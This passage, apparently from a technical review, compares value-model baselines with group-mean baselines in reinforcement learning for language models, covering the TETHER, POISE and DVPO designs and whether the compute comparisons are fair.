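| Reasoning puzzles, 1 response per prompt | correct answer | beat the ordinary value model, which levelled off earlier |
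| Reasoning puzzles, 8 responses | correct answer | small gain; both value models beat the group mean |
| Predicting program inputs and outputs, 4 responses | the other 3 responses and their rewards | beat both; the ordinary value model was slightly below the group mean |
| Sudoku, 4 responses | the solved grid | largest gain over the ordinary value model |

The Sudoku result shows how extra information can simplify the value model's task. The policy fills in one cell per turn, and the value model has to predict whether the grid can still be completed correctly. With the solution as input, it only has to compare two grids rather than solve much of the puzzle first.

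These results are training rewards averaged over two or three seeds, so they do not show how well the policies would do on new kinds of problem. The program task also needs a group of responses per prompt, which removes the saving from generating only one. The value model has to read the other responses too, and each can be thousands of tokens long.

Besides the reference answers and grading rubrics, Qi and colleagues tried official solutions, which were available for about 7,300 of their 40,300 problems. Providing them brought a modest improvement.

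*Le Critique* also proposes a baseline called TETHER, which mixes the value model's prediction with the leave-one-out mean:

$$b_{i,t} = \rho\, V(s_{i,t}) + (1 - \rho)\,\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i} R_j$$

The system chooses the $\rho$ that best predicts the observed returns. The value model therefore has little influence early in training, when it is poor, and gains more as it improves. This reduces the risk of using a value model, but training needs both a second network and several responses per prompt.

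### Cheaper sources of value predictions

Two other designs are meant to reduce the computing resources a value model needs. POISE (2026) estimates values from the policy's internal states, and DVPO (2025) pretrains a value model and then freezes it.

The policy already computes its internal states, so a small network that turns them into values requires far less computation than a second transformer. The state just before a token depends only on the prompt and earlier tokens, which makes the prediction a valid baseline. But if the value loss also updates the policy's layers, it can damage the policy, as in the early shared networks. Blocking that gradient avoids the damage but limits the small network to the information the policy's states contain. The network also has to keep learning because those states change as the policy trains.

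A frozen value model needs no gradients or optimiser statistics, so at two bytes per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters takes 14 GB instead of 112 GB. The system still has to run the model once on each response. However, the model's predictions describe an earlier policy. When $\lambda$ is below 1, the resulting bias may grow as the policy moves further from the one that produced the value model's pretraining data.

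### How fair the comparisons are

None of these comparisons between value models and group methods uses the same amount of computation for both. BPCO and Dr. GRPO trained on the same number of responses, which favours BPCO because counting responses leaves out the computation used by its value model. A group method given as much total computation as BPCO could generate more responses or train for longer. This matters most where the results were close, as with Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base.

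However, when responses in a group differ greatly in length, processors can sit idle until the longest one finishes, and a count of computation alone misses this delay. Using a value model with one response per prompt avoids it. Total training time on the same hardware would include both computation and waiting, but of the papers discussed here, only VinePPO plots accuracy against time, and its comparison is with PPO rather than a group method.

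Another problem is that researchers usually know how to tune their own method better than the alternatives. It is therefore useful to check how ordinary value models perform in papers that propose something else, since the value model's success does not help those papers' case. In experiments by Shan and colleagues, VC-PPO matched GRPO. In *Le Critique*, an ordinary value model beat the group mean on reasoning puzzles and fell slightly below it on program prediction. These differences are much smaller than those the VC-PPO and VAPO papers report. They do not rule out a larger benefit from the newer designs, which outside researchers have had less time to test.

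Most of the evidence for value models also comes from tasks with a checkable answer, and it may not apply to ordinary RLHF. Responses in ordinary RLHF are often shorter, so a value model has less to gain from judging partial responses. A learned reward model also has no fixed range, so BPCO's bounded predictions do not carry over directly. The closest recent test is the one with grading rubrics, where BPCO learned faster than the group method but reached a similar final score. For reward models trained on human preferences, the main direct comparison here is still *Back to Basics*, which predates value pretraining and the other recent improvements.
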